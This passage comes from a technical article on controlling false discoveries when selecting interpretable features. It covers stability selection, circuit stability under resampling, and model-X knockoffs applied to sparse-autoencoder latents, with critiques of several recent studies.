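3. For each selected latent, show a language model some documents that activate it strongly and some that don't activate it at all, and ask for a description of the difference.

For film reviews, a description might be "praises the acting". The second step works with any statistical model, so the researcher can control for known influences on the outcome, such as review length.

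Whether a latent's description predicts the outcome is a separate question from whether the latent does. To test a description, the analyst can have a person or a language model mark which held-out documents fit it, then test whether the marks are associated with the outcome. With 20 descriptions, a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level requires a p-value of at most 0.0025, a threshold about 1,600 times higher than the one for 32,768 latents.

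A description usually captures only part of a latent's association with the outcome. If a latent correlates at 0.2 with the outcome, and the marks correlate at 0.6 with the latent, the marks will correlate at only 0.12 with the outcome, unless they are linked to it in some other way. The test then needs about 2.8 times as many documents for the same power. If a description fails the test, the analyst also can't tell whether the latent's association arose by chance or the language model described the latent badly.

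*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) suggests testing earlier. If the autoencoder was trained on a separate collection of texts, its latents are already a fixed list of hypotheses, and the analyst can formally test all of them. This requires correcting for multiple testing across the whole list, but it doesn't require a separate set of documents for choosing latents.

### Stability selection

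Since a single lasso fit can depend on accidents of the sample, the analyst can repeat it on many random parts of the data and keep the features that it selects consistently. Meinshausen and Bühlmann developed this into a method with a bound on the expected number of false selections:

1. Draw a random half of the reviews, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso on that half, lowering λ until *q* features have entered.
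3. Repeat this about 100 times, and record the share of the halves in which each feature entered.
4. Select every feature whose share is at least π.

Let *V* be the number of null features selected and *p* the number of candidates. For π above one half, and under assumptions given below,

E[*V*] ≤ *q*² / ((2π − 1)*p*).

With 512 candidates and π = 0.9, keeping the expected number of false selections to at most one requires *q*² ≤ 0.8 × 512, or about 410, so *q* can be at most 20. With 32,768 candidates, *q* can be at most 161.

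The bound follows from splitting the reviews into two halves that share no data. If the lasso selects 20 of the 512 candidates on each half, and no null feature is more likely to enter than the average candidate, then each null feature enters on a given half with probability at most 20/512, or 3.9%. The two halves are independent, so it enters on both with probability at most 0.15%. A feature that enters on 90% of all halves must enter on both halves in at least 80% of the possible splits. By Markov's inequality, a null feature does this with probability at most 0.15%/0.8, or 0.19%. Summing over the 512 candidates gives at most 0.98 expected false selections.

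The bound limits the expected number of false selections, not their share. If the analyst selects five features with E[*V*] at most 1, one in five could be null on average. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), which applies stability selection to a different base method, notes that the analyst may set the limit above one when a few false selections are tolerable. To control the family-wise error rate instead, the analyst can set the limit to 0.05, because the probability of at least one false selection never exceeds the expected number. With 512 candidates, this reduces *q* to 4.

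A small *q* also limits how many linked features the method can find. If 20 features enter on each half, at most 22 can enter on at least 90% of the halves. With 50 linked latents among the 512 candidates, stability selection at these settings would miss more than half of them, no matter how many reviews the analyst collected.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that the exact value of π matters little between 0.6 and 0.9. In the vitamin data, the four genes ranked highest by stability were all unshuffled, whereas only three of the six unshuffled genes had stood out on the ordinary lasso path. The extra computation is modest, roughly three times that of ten-fold cross-validation when there are more features than observations.

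### Assumptions behind the bound

The derivation needs independent observations, so texts from the same review belong in the same half. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also assume that the lasso does at least as well as random guessing, which is rarely a concern, and that the null features are *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that the lasso is equally likely to select any of them. Exchangeability is much harder to justify for latents, because a null latent that often activates alongside a linked one is far more likely to enter than a null latent that correlates with nothing. For the correlated latent, the probability of entering on one half could be close to 1 rather than 3.9%.

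They tested whether the bound holds in practice by simulating outcomes from two real sets of genetic measurements, whose features are unlikely to be exchangeable. Over 72 settings with 20 runs each, stability selection made far fewer false selections than the cross-validated lasso, with almost the same power, and its number of false selections stayed near the limit. (They give that limit as 2.5, but the formula gives 4 for the settings they describe.) These results are encouraging, but the simulations used at most 12 linked features, placed at random, and sparse autoencoders may produce more troublesome correlations.

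Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the assumptions of exchangeability and better-than-random guessing. They draw the halves in complementary pairs, so that each pair uses every review once (apart from one left over when the number is odd). Their bound applies to features with a low *selection probability*, the probability that the base method selects the feature on a random sample of half the size. Of the features whose selection probability is at most θ, the expected number that survive is at most

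θ/(2π − 1) × the expected number that the base method selects on one half.

For example, if the lasso selects 50 of 1,000 candidates on each half, the average selection probability is 0.05. With π = 0.6, the factor is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, so the procedure selects at most a quarter as many features with below-average selection probabilities as a single fit does. The bound holds for any number of pairs.

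Shah and Samworth also give a tighter bound that applies when the share of pairs in which a feature enters on both halves has a single-peaked distribution. This was typical in their simulations. For 512 candidates, π = 0.9 and 50 pairs, the tighter bound allows about 34 features per half instead of 20.

Dropping the assumptions weakens the claim. The bound covers features with a low selection probability, which aren't necessarily null, and it doesn't cover a null feature that the lasso selects on nearly every half.

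Some software uses the name "stability selection" with settings that make the bound useless. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) presents a package that marks a feature as selected in a run if its importance is above the median, and keeps features selected in at least 70% of runs. About half the features are selected in each run, so the formula with *q* = *p*/2 and π = 0.7 gives a limit of 0.625*p* false selections, or 320 among 512 candidates. The package may well achieve Barnard's aim of producing a list that recurs when the data change slightly, but recurrence alone doesn't limit the number of null features on the list.

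### How much circuits change when the data change

Researchers have also applied these ideas to *circuits*, small subnetworks said to carry out a particular behaviour. Here the candidates are the model's components or the connections between them, called edges.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits vary from sample to sample in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They studied *EAP-IG* (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a fast method for scoring edges. It takes pairs of prompts, one normal and one altered so that the correct answer changes. For each edge, it uses gradients to estimate how much the model's output would change if the edge carried its value from the altered prompt. It averages these scores over many pairs and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

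They used three small language models and three tasks: naming the person who receives something in a story, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. For each pair of model and task, they drew 100 *bootstrap* datasets, made by resampling the original prompts with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each. They compared circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured each circuit's error, the share of prompts on which it gives a different answer from the full model.

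| What changed between searches | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling of the prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same kind of source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

An index of 0.561 means that two circuits of 20 edges share about 14. Surprisingly, bootstrap samples gave less consistent circuits than new prompts did, even though resampling is supposed to imitate collecting new data. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so it may contain less information than a new dataset of the same size. A circuit may therefore change less in a real replication than the index of 0.561 suggests. The rows also aren't fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for verb agreement.

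Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When computed exactly, without the gradient approximation, the effect of a typical edge in GPT-2 small had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With the simplest gradient approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

The choice of settings mattered even more than the choice of prompts. On the task with years, seven versions of the method found circuits of 10 to 33 edges in one Llama model. Six of these circuits had almost the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, but one of the six had a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the most central circuit. Circuits with almost no edges in common therefore matched the model's answers about equally well. On the other two tasks, every version found a circuit that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the instability of those circuits is less informative.

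Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. This would be a useful check, but it weights all edges equally, so a circuit with many borderline edges could fail it even if the same core edges appeared in every sample.

### Varying the settings instead of the data

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) adapts stability selection to the choice of pruning thresholds for an *attribution graph*, which represents a model's computation on one prompt as a network of latents with weighted edges between them. Analysts prune these graphs by removing nodes and edges with little influence, and the result depends on the threshold they set for each. CIRCUS prunes the same graph with several combinations of thresholds and keeps only the edges that remain every time.

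The combinations must not be nested. If each stricter setting keeps a subset of what the milder ones keep, the edges common to all of them are just those kept by the strictest. This happened on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B when Parekh used three nested settings. With nine settings that combined strict node thresholds with mild edge thresholds, and the reverse, the common circuit matched a single setting's result on only eight prompts. The common circuits were about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that survived at least one setting, but retained about 81% of the total edge weight in the full graph.

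Parekh says the method has no formal error guarantee, because the settings are fixed and not exchangeable. The lack of independent data is a more basic obstacle, since Shah and Samworth's bound doesn't need exchangeability. The bound is strong because it squares a small probability, which is valid only when the two halves of the data are independent. Suppose an edge that plays no real part in the behaviour has a 3.9% chance of getting a large weight by accident. The chance of this happening in both of two independent halves is 0.15%. But when CIRCUS prunes the same graph twice, the accidental weight is present both times, so the edge's chance of surviving both prunings can still be 3.9%. Adding more settings doesn't change this. The common circuit can't contain more false edges than the smallest pruned graph has edges, but nothing limits how many of that graph's edges are false.

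The scores in CIRCUS therefore measure how little an edge's inclusion depends on the thresholds. Parekh compares them to posterior inclusion probabilities (explained in a later section), but the scores are not probabilities that an edge belongs in the circuit.

Parekh did test the circuits by intervention. On 20 prompts, he replaced the activations of the common circuit's nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer. This shifted the output towards that answer by an average of 19.4. The shift was 6.8 for the same number of random nodes, 1.6 for nodes with similar influence scores, and 34.2 for all the nodes that survived in at least one setting. This is good evidence that the circuit as a whole matters, but the evidence for individual edges is weaker. In an analysis with three settings, the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

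### Certifying that a circuit will not change

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go back to varying the data, but prove a different kind of guarantee. Their method deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability *d*, finds a circuit from the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component if the component's selection probability is reliably above a threshold τ, and excludes it if the probability is reliably below 1 − τ. Otherwise it abstains, which in practice also leaves the component out. The decisions are supposed to hold, with 99.9% confidence, for any dataset that differs from the original by at most *r* added, removed or replaced examples, where *r* is

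log(1.5 − τ)/log *d*, rounded down.

In the main image experiments, *d* is 0.6 and τ is 0.95, so *r* is 1 and the guarantee covers a change to one example. To cover five changes with the same τ, the method would have to delete about 89% of the examples each time.

The formula is easiest to understand when only one example is replaced. The replacement can affect a run only if the run keeps it, which happens 40% of the time, so it can lower a component's selection probability by at most 0.4. A component that started at 0.95 would still have at least 0.55, so it would keep its majority. But it might fall below the threshold of 0.95, and the method would then abstain. Anani and colleagues state that the decision stays the same, but this argument shows only that the component keeps its majority.

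In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the task accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 38% to 75% fewer edges. For image classification, Anani and colleagues report that certified circuits were smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. On ImageNet photographs, a large image network using only its certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with about a third of its channels, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits. On unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits reached 94%, compared with 7% for the full network.

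That last result calls for caution because the experiment tested each class's circuit only on images of that class. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles. A faithful circuit would also have reproduced the network's mistakes and scored close to 7%. The high accuracy may show that the circuits favour their own class, which reveals little about how the network reaches its decisions.

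Anani and colleagues also looked at which images activated the components that the method left out. For the class "digital watch", many of these responded to hands and wrists, while the included components responded to watch faces. Varying the data helped remove this misleading cue, presumably because some photographs showed no wrist. If every photograph had shown a watch on a wrist, a component that responded to wrists could have appeared in every run and received a certificate.

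### Null features that are always selected

Meinshausen and Bühlmann give a simple case in which the lasso selects a null feature. Let *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *e*, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent with variance 1 and the noise *e* has variance 0.25. A third feature, *x*₃, does not affect *y* but has a correlation of ρ with both *x*₁ and *x*₂. If ρ is above 0.5, the lasso selects *x*₃ along with *x*₁ and *x*₂ on nearly every sample.

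At ρ = 0.6, for instance, *x*₃ has a correlation of 0.80 with *y*, while *x*₁ and *x*₂ each have a correlation of only 0.67. So *x*₃ enters first. With unlimited data and λ measured on the scale of the coefficients, *x*₁ and *x*₂ enter when λ falls to 0.7. After that, the coefficients are

- 1 − 1.43λ for *x*₁ and for *x*₂
- 0.71λ for *x*₃

The coefficient of *x*₃ reaches zero only when λ does. This is again due to shrinkage. The penalty leaves part of *x*₁ and part of *x*₂ in the residual, and *x*₃ correlates with both parts. Any large enough subsample gives the same result, so stability selection would keep *x*₃ at any threshold. The error bound doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the null features are exchangeable, and *x*₃ is far more likely to enter than the others.

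Their remedy is the *randomised lasso*, which gives each feature its own random penalty in each run. Suppose each penalty is either λ or 2λ, with equal probability. In the example with ρ = 0.6, *x*₃ stays out when its penalty is more than 0.6 times the sum of the other two. This happens 3/8 of the time, when *x*₃ has the doubled penalty and at least one of the others doesn't. So *x*₃ enters in about 63% of runs, while *x*₁ and *x*₂ enter in every run if λ is small. A threshold of 0.9 then separates *x*₃ from the other two. In the vitamin data, the randomised lasso ranked all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) has the same aim, but adds random noise to the features.

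These methods can separate *x*₃ from *x*₁ and *x*₂ only because the data contain all three. If the model relies on something that no latent captures, a latent that correlates with it can have a real association with the verdict even given all the other latents, and no choice of penalties or subsamples will remove that association. In Marks and colleagues' biographies, where gender perfectly predicted profession, the lasso could have selected a latent that tracked gender in 100% of the subsamples, and the analyst could not have told from this stability that the latent wasn't about profession.

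## Comparing each feature with a synthetic copy

A lasso fit returns a list of features but doesn't estimate how many of them are null. An analyst can estimate this by adding fake features that have no influence on the outcome and counting how often they look important. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) built a selection method for linear regression on this idea. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) extended it to any relationship between the features and the outcome, but the extended method, *model-X knockoffs*, requires the analyst to know how the features are distributed.

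A *knockoff* is a synthetic copy of a feature that keeps its correlations with the other features but carries no further information about the outcome. Comparing each feature with its knockoff tests whether the feature is associated with the outcome, conditional on the other features.

### What makes a copy valid

Shuffling a latent's activities among the reviews would not give a valid copy, because it would remove the latent's correlations with other latents. In the earlier example, *y* = *x*₁ + *e*, and *x*₂ does not affect *y* but has a correlation of 0.8 with *x*₁. The correlation of *x*₂ with *y* is 0.57, while that of a shuffled *x*₂ is about zero, so *x*₂ would look important by comparison. A valid copy of *x*₂ must correlate with *x*₁ as strongly as *x*₂ does.

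Model-X knockoffs must meet two conditions:

- *Exchangeability*: if the analyst swaps any set of features with their copies, the joint distribution of all the features and copies stays the same.
- *Conditional independence*: given the real features, the copies are independent of the outcome.

An analyst who generates the copies without using the outcome meets the condition of conditional independence automatically. Exchangeability is much harder to achieve, because it concerns the whole joint distribution and not only the correlations. If the features are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, however, there is a simple formula:

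**x̃** = **x** − *S*Σ⁻¹**x** + Gaussian noise with covariance 2*S* − *S*Σ⁻¹*S*.

Here *S* is a diagonal matrix with entries *s*ⱼ. Each copy has the same covariances with the other features as its original, but its covariance with the original is *s*ⱼ less than the original's variance. A larger *s*ⱼ makes the copy less like its original, which makes a real effect easier to detect.

For two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the largest *s* that can be used for both is 0.4. The copy of *x*₁ is then −0.11*x*₁ + 0.89*x*₂ plus noise, and the copy's correlation with *x*₁ is 0.6. The correlations with *y* are as follows.

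| Feature | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ (influences *y*) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| *x*₂ (null) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The copy of *x*₂ has the same misleading association with *y* as *x*₂ itself, so the comparison cancels it out.

Near-duplicates make the comparison much less sensitive. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ have a correlation of 0.99, *s* can be at most 0.02, so each copy has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. The simplest version of the method, *equicorrelated* knockoffs, uses the same *s* for every feature and sets it to twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, up to a maximum of 1. A single pair of near-duplicates then makes every copy nearly identical to its original. The analyst can instead choose a separate *s*ⱼ for each feature, but *Whiteout* (2021) points out that it is generally impossible to maximise all of them at once.

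### Why null features have random signs

With the copies in hand, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Fit one model to the features and copies together.
2. Compute an importance score for each feature, *Z*ⱼ, and for its copy, *Z̃*ⱼ. The absolute value of a lasso coefficient is a common choice.
3. Compute *W*ⱼ = *Z*ⱼ − *Z̃*ⱼ.
4. Select every feature whose *W*ⱼ is at least some threshold τ.

Many other scores work, as long as swapping a feature with its copy reverses the sign of that feature's *W* and leaves every other *W* unchanged.

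Suppose feature *j* is null. Exchangeability means that swapping it with its copy doesn't change the joint distribution of the features and copies. The swap doesn't change their relationship to the outcome either, because neither the feature nor its copy adds information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Since the swap turns *W*ⱼ into −*W*ⱼ without changing the distribution of the data, the two signs are equally likely. The same argument applies to swapping any set of null features at once, so their signs behave like independent flips of a fair coin, even given the sizes of all the *W*s.

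A relevant feature should usually score higher than its copy, which gives it a positive *W*. For any threshold *t*, the number of null features with *W* ≥ *t* has the same distribution as the number with *W* ≤ −*t*. The analyst can't tell which features are null, but can count all features with *W* ≤ −*t*. As *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, this count tends to overestimate the number of false selections, because it may include relevant features that scored lower than their copies by chance.

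### The knockoff+ threshold

The *knockoff+* rule uses the smallest *t* for which

(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*,

where *q* is the target FDR. If no *t* qualifies, it selects nothing. Suppose *q* is 0.1 and a search gives these counts:

| *t* | *W* ≥ *t* | *W* ≤ −*t* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 2 | 0.150 |
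| 0.3 | 45 | 3 | 0.089 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 9 | 0.167 |

Of these thresholds, the rule picks 0.3 and selects 45 features, even though the ratio is too high at 0.4.

*Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs* (2026) gives a short proof that this controls the FDR. Let *M*⁺ be the number of null features with *W* ≥ τ, and *M*⁻ the number with *W* ≤ −τ. Because *M*⁻ is at most the total number of features with *W* ≤ −τ, the share of false selections is at most

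*q* × *M*⁺/(1 + *M*⁻).

For a fixed threshold τ, if *N* null features have |*W*| ≥ τ and the sign of each *W* is a fair coin flip, then the expectation of *M*⁺/(1 + *M*⁻) is 1 − 2⁻ᴺ, so the FDR is below *q*. The expectation is still at most 1 when the threshold depends on the data, but proving this requires a further argument.

Some software leaves out the 1 in the numerator. This version controls only a modified FDR, which adds 1/*q* to the number of selected features before computing the share that are false. The difference matters when few features are relevant. If every feature is null, the feature with the largest |*W*| has a positive *W* half the time, and in those cases the version without the 1 always selects at least one feature. Its FDR is therefore at least 50%, whatever the value of *q*.

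The added 1 also sets a minimum size for any nonempty selection. The numerator is at least 1, so the ratio can be *q* or less only if at least 1/*q* features have *W* ≥ *t*. Knockoff+ therefore selects either no features or at least 10 at *q* = 0.1, 20 at 0.05 and 100 at 0.01.

This makes the method unsuitable when only a few features matter. Suppose exactly eight latents are relevant, and all have a larger *W* than any null latent. At *q* = 0.1, knockoff+ needs two more latents to reach the minimum of ten. It gets them if the next two latents in order of |*W*| both have a positive sign, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it almost always selects nothing, however strong the eight effects are. When it does select latents, it usually takes every one before the first negative sign. These selections include three null latents on average, and the average share of null latents is about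 26%. The FDR is only about 7%, because the runs that select nothing count as zero.

### Using knockoffs with neural networks

The scores can come from any model, including a neural network. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018) found in *DeepPINK* that training a network on the features and their copies often gave very low power. They instead added a layer that combines each feature only with its own copy, using two weights that start out equal. A feature's or copy's importance is its weight in this layer multiplied by a measure of how strongly the rest of the network uses the pair. *W* is the squared importance of the feature minus the squared importance of its copy.

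The simulations used 1,000 observations and a target false discovery rate of 0.2. In the linear setting, 30 features influenced the outcome. In the nonlinear setting, the outcome depended on the cube of a weighted sum of ten features. Each result is an average over 20 repetitions.

| Features | Setting | DeepPINK: FDR | DeepPINK: power | Ordinary network: FDR | Ordinary network: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
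| 50 | Linear | 0.046 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 400 | Linear | 0.022 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 3,000 | Linear | 0.046 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 50 | Nonlinear | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| 400 | Nonlinear | 0.022 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 | Nonlinear | 0.051 | 1.00 | 0.046 | 0.31 |

Lu and colleagues say that the ordinary network also controlled the FDR. Its estimated FDR with 400 features was 0.29, which is above the target, though 20 repetitions are too few for a precise estimate. The features were Gaussian, so the formula for the copies was appropriate. In a test on real HIV data, the features were the presence or absence of mutations, which is not Gaussian. For one drug, DeepPINK still selected 18 mutations, all on an independent list of mutations associated with treatment.

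Roquero Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Knockoffs for the Mass*, also used the copies in the importance score. Permutation importance creates unrealistic rows, which can make the copy of a relevant feature look important too and so hide the feature's effect. Their *swap* score replaces a feature with its knockoff and measures the fall in accuracy. If exchangeability holds, the altered rows still resemble the training data. *Swap Integral* refines this score by moving each value gradually towards its copy's value and then past it, up to ten times the distance between them, and adding up the effect along the way.

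The simulations tested the scores on features drawn from mixtures of 5, 10 and 20 Gaussian clusters, with outcomes that were polynomials of the relevant features. Swap Integral had the highest power throughout, and the power of the permutation score fell as the number of clusters rose. The copies came from a fitted mixture, and the FDR stayed at or below the target in all these simulations.

In Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, a weight's importance is the largest penalty at which it stays nonzero after training. One of their methods adds up the importance of the first-layer weights attached to each feature. Another also uses the weights of the later layers. They then train the network ten times and keep the features that are selected often enough. With 100 Gaussian features, 33 of them relevant, and a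 target FDR of 0.1, they report these results:

| Method | FDR | Power |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, one training | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| All layers, one training | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| First layer, ten trainings | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| All layers, ten trainings | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Both methods, ten trainings | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The results for ten trainings are less certain than they look. They may describe one dataset rather than an average over many, because they equal 26, 16 and 32 out of 33, the numbers of features in the single selections that Liao and colleagues list elsewhere. In a similar experiment with three outcome classes and ten relevant features, two of the methods that combine ten trainings had an FDR of 0.29.

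Neither knockoff guarantee clearly covers these methods. Liao and colleagues generate copies using the older construction for linear regression. According to *Whiteout*, that construction's guarantee requires *W* to depend on the data only through the products of the columns with one another and with the outcome, but the weights of a trained network depend on much more. Liao and colleagues also use the threshold without the added 1. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, they set *q* to 0.01 and selected between 2 and 21 features, where knockoff+ would have selected none.

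In *DeepROCK*, Chen, Noble and Lu (2023) looked for pairs of features that influence the outcome jointly, beyond their separate effects. Standard interaction scores failed to control the FDR because two individually important features score highly as a pair even when they don't interact. Dividing each pair's score by the geometric mean of the two individual scores brought the FDR below the target in their simulations.

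### Enkhbayar's search for sentiment latents

Enkhbayar applied model-X knockoffs to the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using the human labels of 4,096 film-review sentences from SST-2. He generated equicorrelated Gaussian copies of the latents, fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to all 1,024 latents and copies, and computed *W* from the absolute coefficients.

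At *q* = 0.1, knockoff+ selected 129 latents, with a threshold of 0.158. The top latent had a *W* of 1.553 and was active on 74% of the sentences, but the third (1.289) was active on only 5.2%. *W* averaged 0.363 for the selected latents and 0.011 for the others. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations.

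The screen didn't use the labels, so it was sound in that respect. But the 512 latents it kept are only 1.6% of the total, and we can infer little about the rest from the percentages. A latent might also be selected only because it correlates with one of the 32,256 that the screen removed, since the test accounts only for the other 511 that it kept.

#### Gaussian copies of sparse latents

According to the abstract, the guarantee relies on a Gaussian approximation of the latents' distribution. Elsewhere the paper claims that the guarantee doesn't assume normality, which isn't true of the method it used. Latent activities are never negative and are mostly zero. The third-ranked latent is zero on about 95% of the sentences, but its Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero and is sometimes negative. Swapping the two therefore changes the joint distribution, which violates exchangeability.

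A failure of exchangeability doesn't always produce false discoveries. Small errors in the assumed distribution do little harm, but larger ones can be serious. If null features have a positive *W* with probability *r* instead of one half, and their signs are otherwise independent, the bound on the FDR rises from *q* to *q* × *r*/(1 − *r*). For *q* = 0.1, the bound would be 15% if *r* were 0.6, and 40% if *r* were 0.8.

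Roquero Gimenez and colleagues give an example of such a failure. They drew 30 features from a mixture of three Gaussian clusters. Ten influenced the outcome, ten were null but correlated with those, and ten were null and independent of them. The correlations existed within the clusters but were barely visible in the covariance matrix of the whole dataset. Copies based on a single Gaussian therefore lacked the null features' correlations with the relevant ones, so the correlated null features scored much higher than their copies. With a target FDR of 0.2, the actual FDR over 40 repetitions was 0.56. It was 0.18 with copies from a three-cluster mixture.

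Liao and colleagues also found higher error rates with skewed features. In one setting, they drew features from a gamma distribution, which is never negative and has a long right tail, and the FDR reached 0.29 at a target of 0.1. Their omission of the 1 could account for some of the excess. Latents are skewed too, and two latents may well be correlated in some kinds of sentence but not in others. These results show that the 10% guarantee doesn't apply to Enkhbayar's search, though they don't establish the search's actual error rate.

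#### What the unselected latents show

Even with perfect copies, failing to select a latent would not show that it is noise. A latent may have too weak an effect to detect in 4,096 sentences, or have a near-duplicate that makes it redundant. Equicorrelated copies add to the problem. Enkhbayar reports that *s* was capped at 0.95 but not what value it took. If it was small, the copies were close to their originals and the test had little power. (In a comparison on GPT-2, which a later section describes, Gaussian knockoffs selected nothing at all.)

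The signs of *W* give a rough check on the 25% figure. Of the 512 latents, 332 had a positive *W* and 180 did not. If the copies were valid, at least half the null latents should be among the 180 on average, which implies at most about 360 null latents and at least about 152 relevant ones. The standard error of this estimate is about 19, so the data are compatible with 25% but also with a considerably higher share.

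About half of all null features should have a negative *W*, and some of these values will be far below zero by chance. The knockoff+ threshold relies on this when it uses the negative values to estimate the number of false selections. Enkhbayar selected 129 latents at *q* = 0.1, so at most 11 latents can have had *W* ≤ −0.158. A relevant latent can also have a negative *W* if its copy is so similar that the lasso happened to favour the copy. Enkhbayar, however, interprets the latents with the most negative *W* (the lowest was −0.445) as misleading features that correlate with sentiment without reflecting a genuine mechanism.

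#### The strength of the separation

Enkhbayar cites two measures of how clearly the selected latents stand out. Their average *W* was 5.4 times the average |*W*| of the other latents, and the difference in average *W* was 1.79 standard deviations. But selecting the latents with the largest *W* guarantees a gap. If every *W* were drawn at random from the same Gaussian centred on zero, selecting the top 25.2% would give a ratio of 2.0 and a difference of 2.7 standard deviations by the same formula, so the difference of 1.79 is not evidence of real effects. The ratio of 5.4 is higher than Gaussian noise would give, but noise with more extreme values also gives higher ratios.

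The reported accuracy of 77.4% is also hard to interpret. One figure's caption attributes it to a classifier that used only the selected latents, but the main text attributes it to the regression on all 512 latents and their copies. The difference matters because Enkhbayar measured accuracy on the same sentences he used to fit the classifier. With 4,096 random labels, an ordinary least-squares classifier would get about 72% of its training labels right using 1,024 random columns, and about 57% using 129. The lasso penalty would lower both figures, but 77.4% is much less impressive for the larger model. Measuring accuracy on held-out sentences would have avoided the problem.

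The study used a single random seed, so it can't show how much the list of 129 would change with a new set of copies. It also can't measure the share of false discoveries, because nobody knows which latents are relevant. Enkhbayar suggests that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 are false, but controlling the FDR doesn't limit the share in any one list. He acknowledges that the selected latents are statistically associated with the labels but may have no causal role.

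### Checking the copies

An analyst can test exchangeability directly:

1. Put each review's activities and their copies side by side in one row.
2. In a random half of the rows, swap a chosen set of latents with their copies.
3. Train a classifier to recognise the swapped rows, and measure its accuracy on held-out rows.

If the copies are valid, no classifier can tell whether a feature and its copy have been swapped with more than 50% accuracy on average. For Enkhbayar's third-ranked latent, a simple rule would reach about 97%. On 95% of the sentences, the latent is exactly zero and its copy isn't, so the position of the zero shows whether the two were swapped. The rule guesses on the remaining 5%.

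An accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that the copies are valid, because a better classifier might find a difference. It also doesn't show that the copies are useful. As Roquero Gimenez and colleagues point out, exact duplicates of the features satisfy exchangeability but make every *W* zero. The analyst should therefore report how strongly each latent correlates with its copy as well.

*Planted signals* show whether a failure of exchangeability matters in practice. The analyst keeps the real activities, picks 50 latents at random, and generates an artificial verdict from them. They then run the whole search on this verdict and calculate the share of selections that are false, meaning latents not among the 50. The average share over a few hundred repetitions with different latents estimates the FDR for outcomes of this kind. If it is well above *q*, the copies are not good enough. The same experiment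 measures power, which would help to interpret the unselected latents.

The artificial verdicts should vary in form, because copies that work for a simple weighted sum may fail for a more complicated outcome. The analyst can also run the search on shuffled verdicts, for which every latent is null. Knockoff+ at *q* = 0.1 should then select any latents at most 10% of the time. Roquero Gimenez and colleagues planted outcomes in three real datasets but reported only power, because they said they couldn't draw new rows to measure the FDR. They knew which features were null, so they could still have reported the average share of false selections as a useful check.

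### Better copies and more stable selections

If the copies fail these checks, the analyst can replace the Gaussian with a more flexible model of the latents, the simplest being a Gaussian mixture. For each review, the analyst randomly draws a cluster, using each cluster's probability given the review's activities, then applies the Gaussian formula with that cluster's mean and covariance. A mixture still can't reproduce exact zeros. *DeepROCK* uses KnockoffGAN, which trains a neural network to generate copies without assuming a particular distribution, and lists three other methods based on neural networks. The network can learn the distribution badly, so its copies need the same checks.

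The analyst can handle near-duplicates by grouping the latents before generating copies and swapping only whole groups. Suppose two latents have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and none with the rest. If each must be exchangeable with its own copy separately, the copies have a correlation of at least 0.98 with their originals. If only the pair as a whole must be exchangeable, the copies can be independent of the originals, which gives the test far more power. A discovery then means that at least one latent in the group is relevant. Enkhbayar suggests testing groups first and then the latents within the selected groups. The minimum of 1/*q* also applies to groups, so knockoff+ needs at least about ten relevant groups to work reliably at *q* = 0.1.

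Generating the copies involves random noise, so two runs on the same reviews can select different latents. In the example with eight relevant latents, one run may select ten and the next none. Repeating the procedure shows how much the selection varies, but keeping the latents that appear in most runs does not by itself guarantee an FDR of at most *q*.

One way to combine the runs is to convert each into *e-values*, non-negative measures of evidence whose expectation is at most one when the null hypothesis is true. With *m* candidates, a latent gets

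*m* / (1 + number of latents with *W* ≤ −τ)

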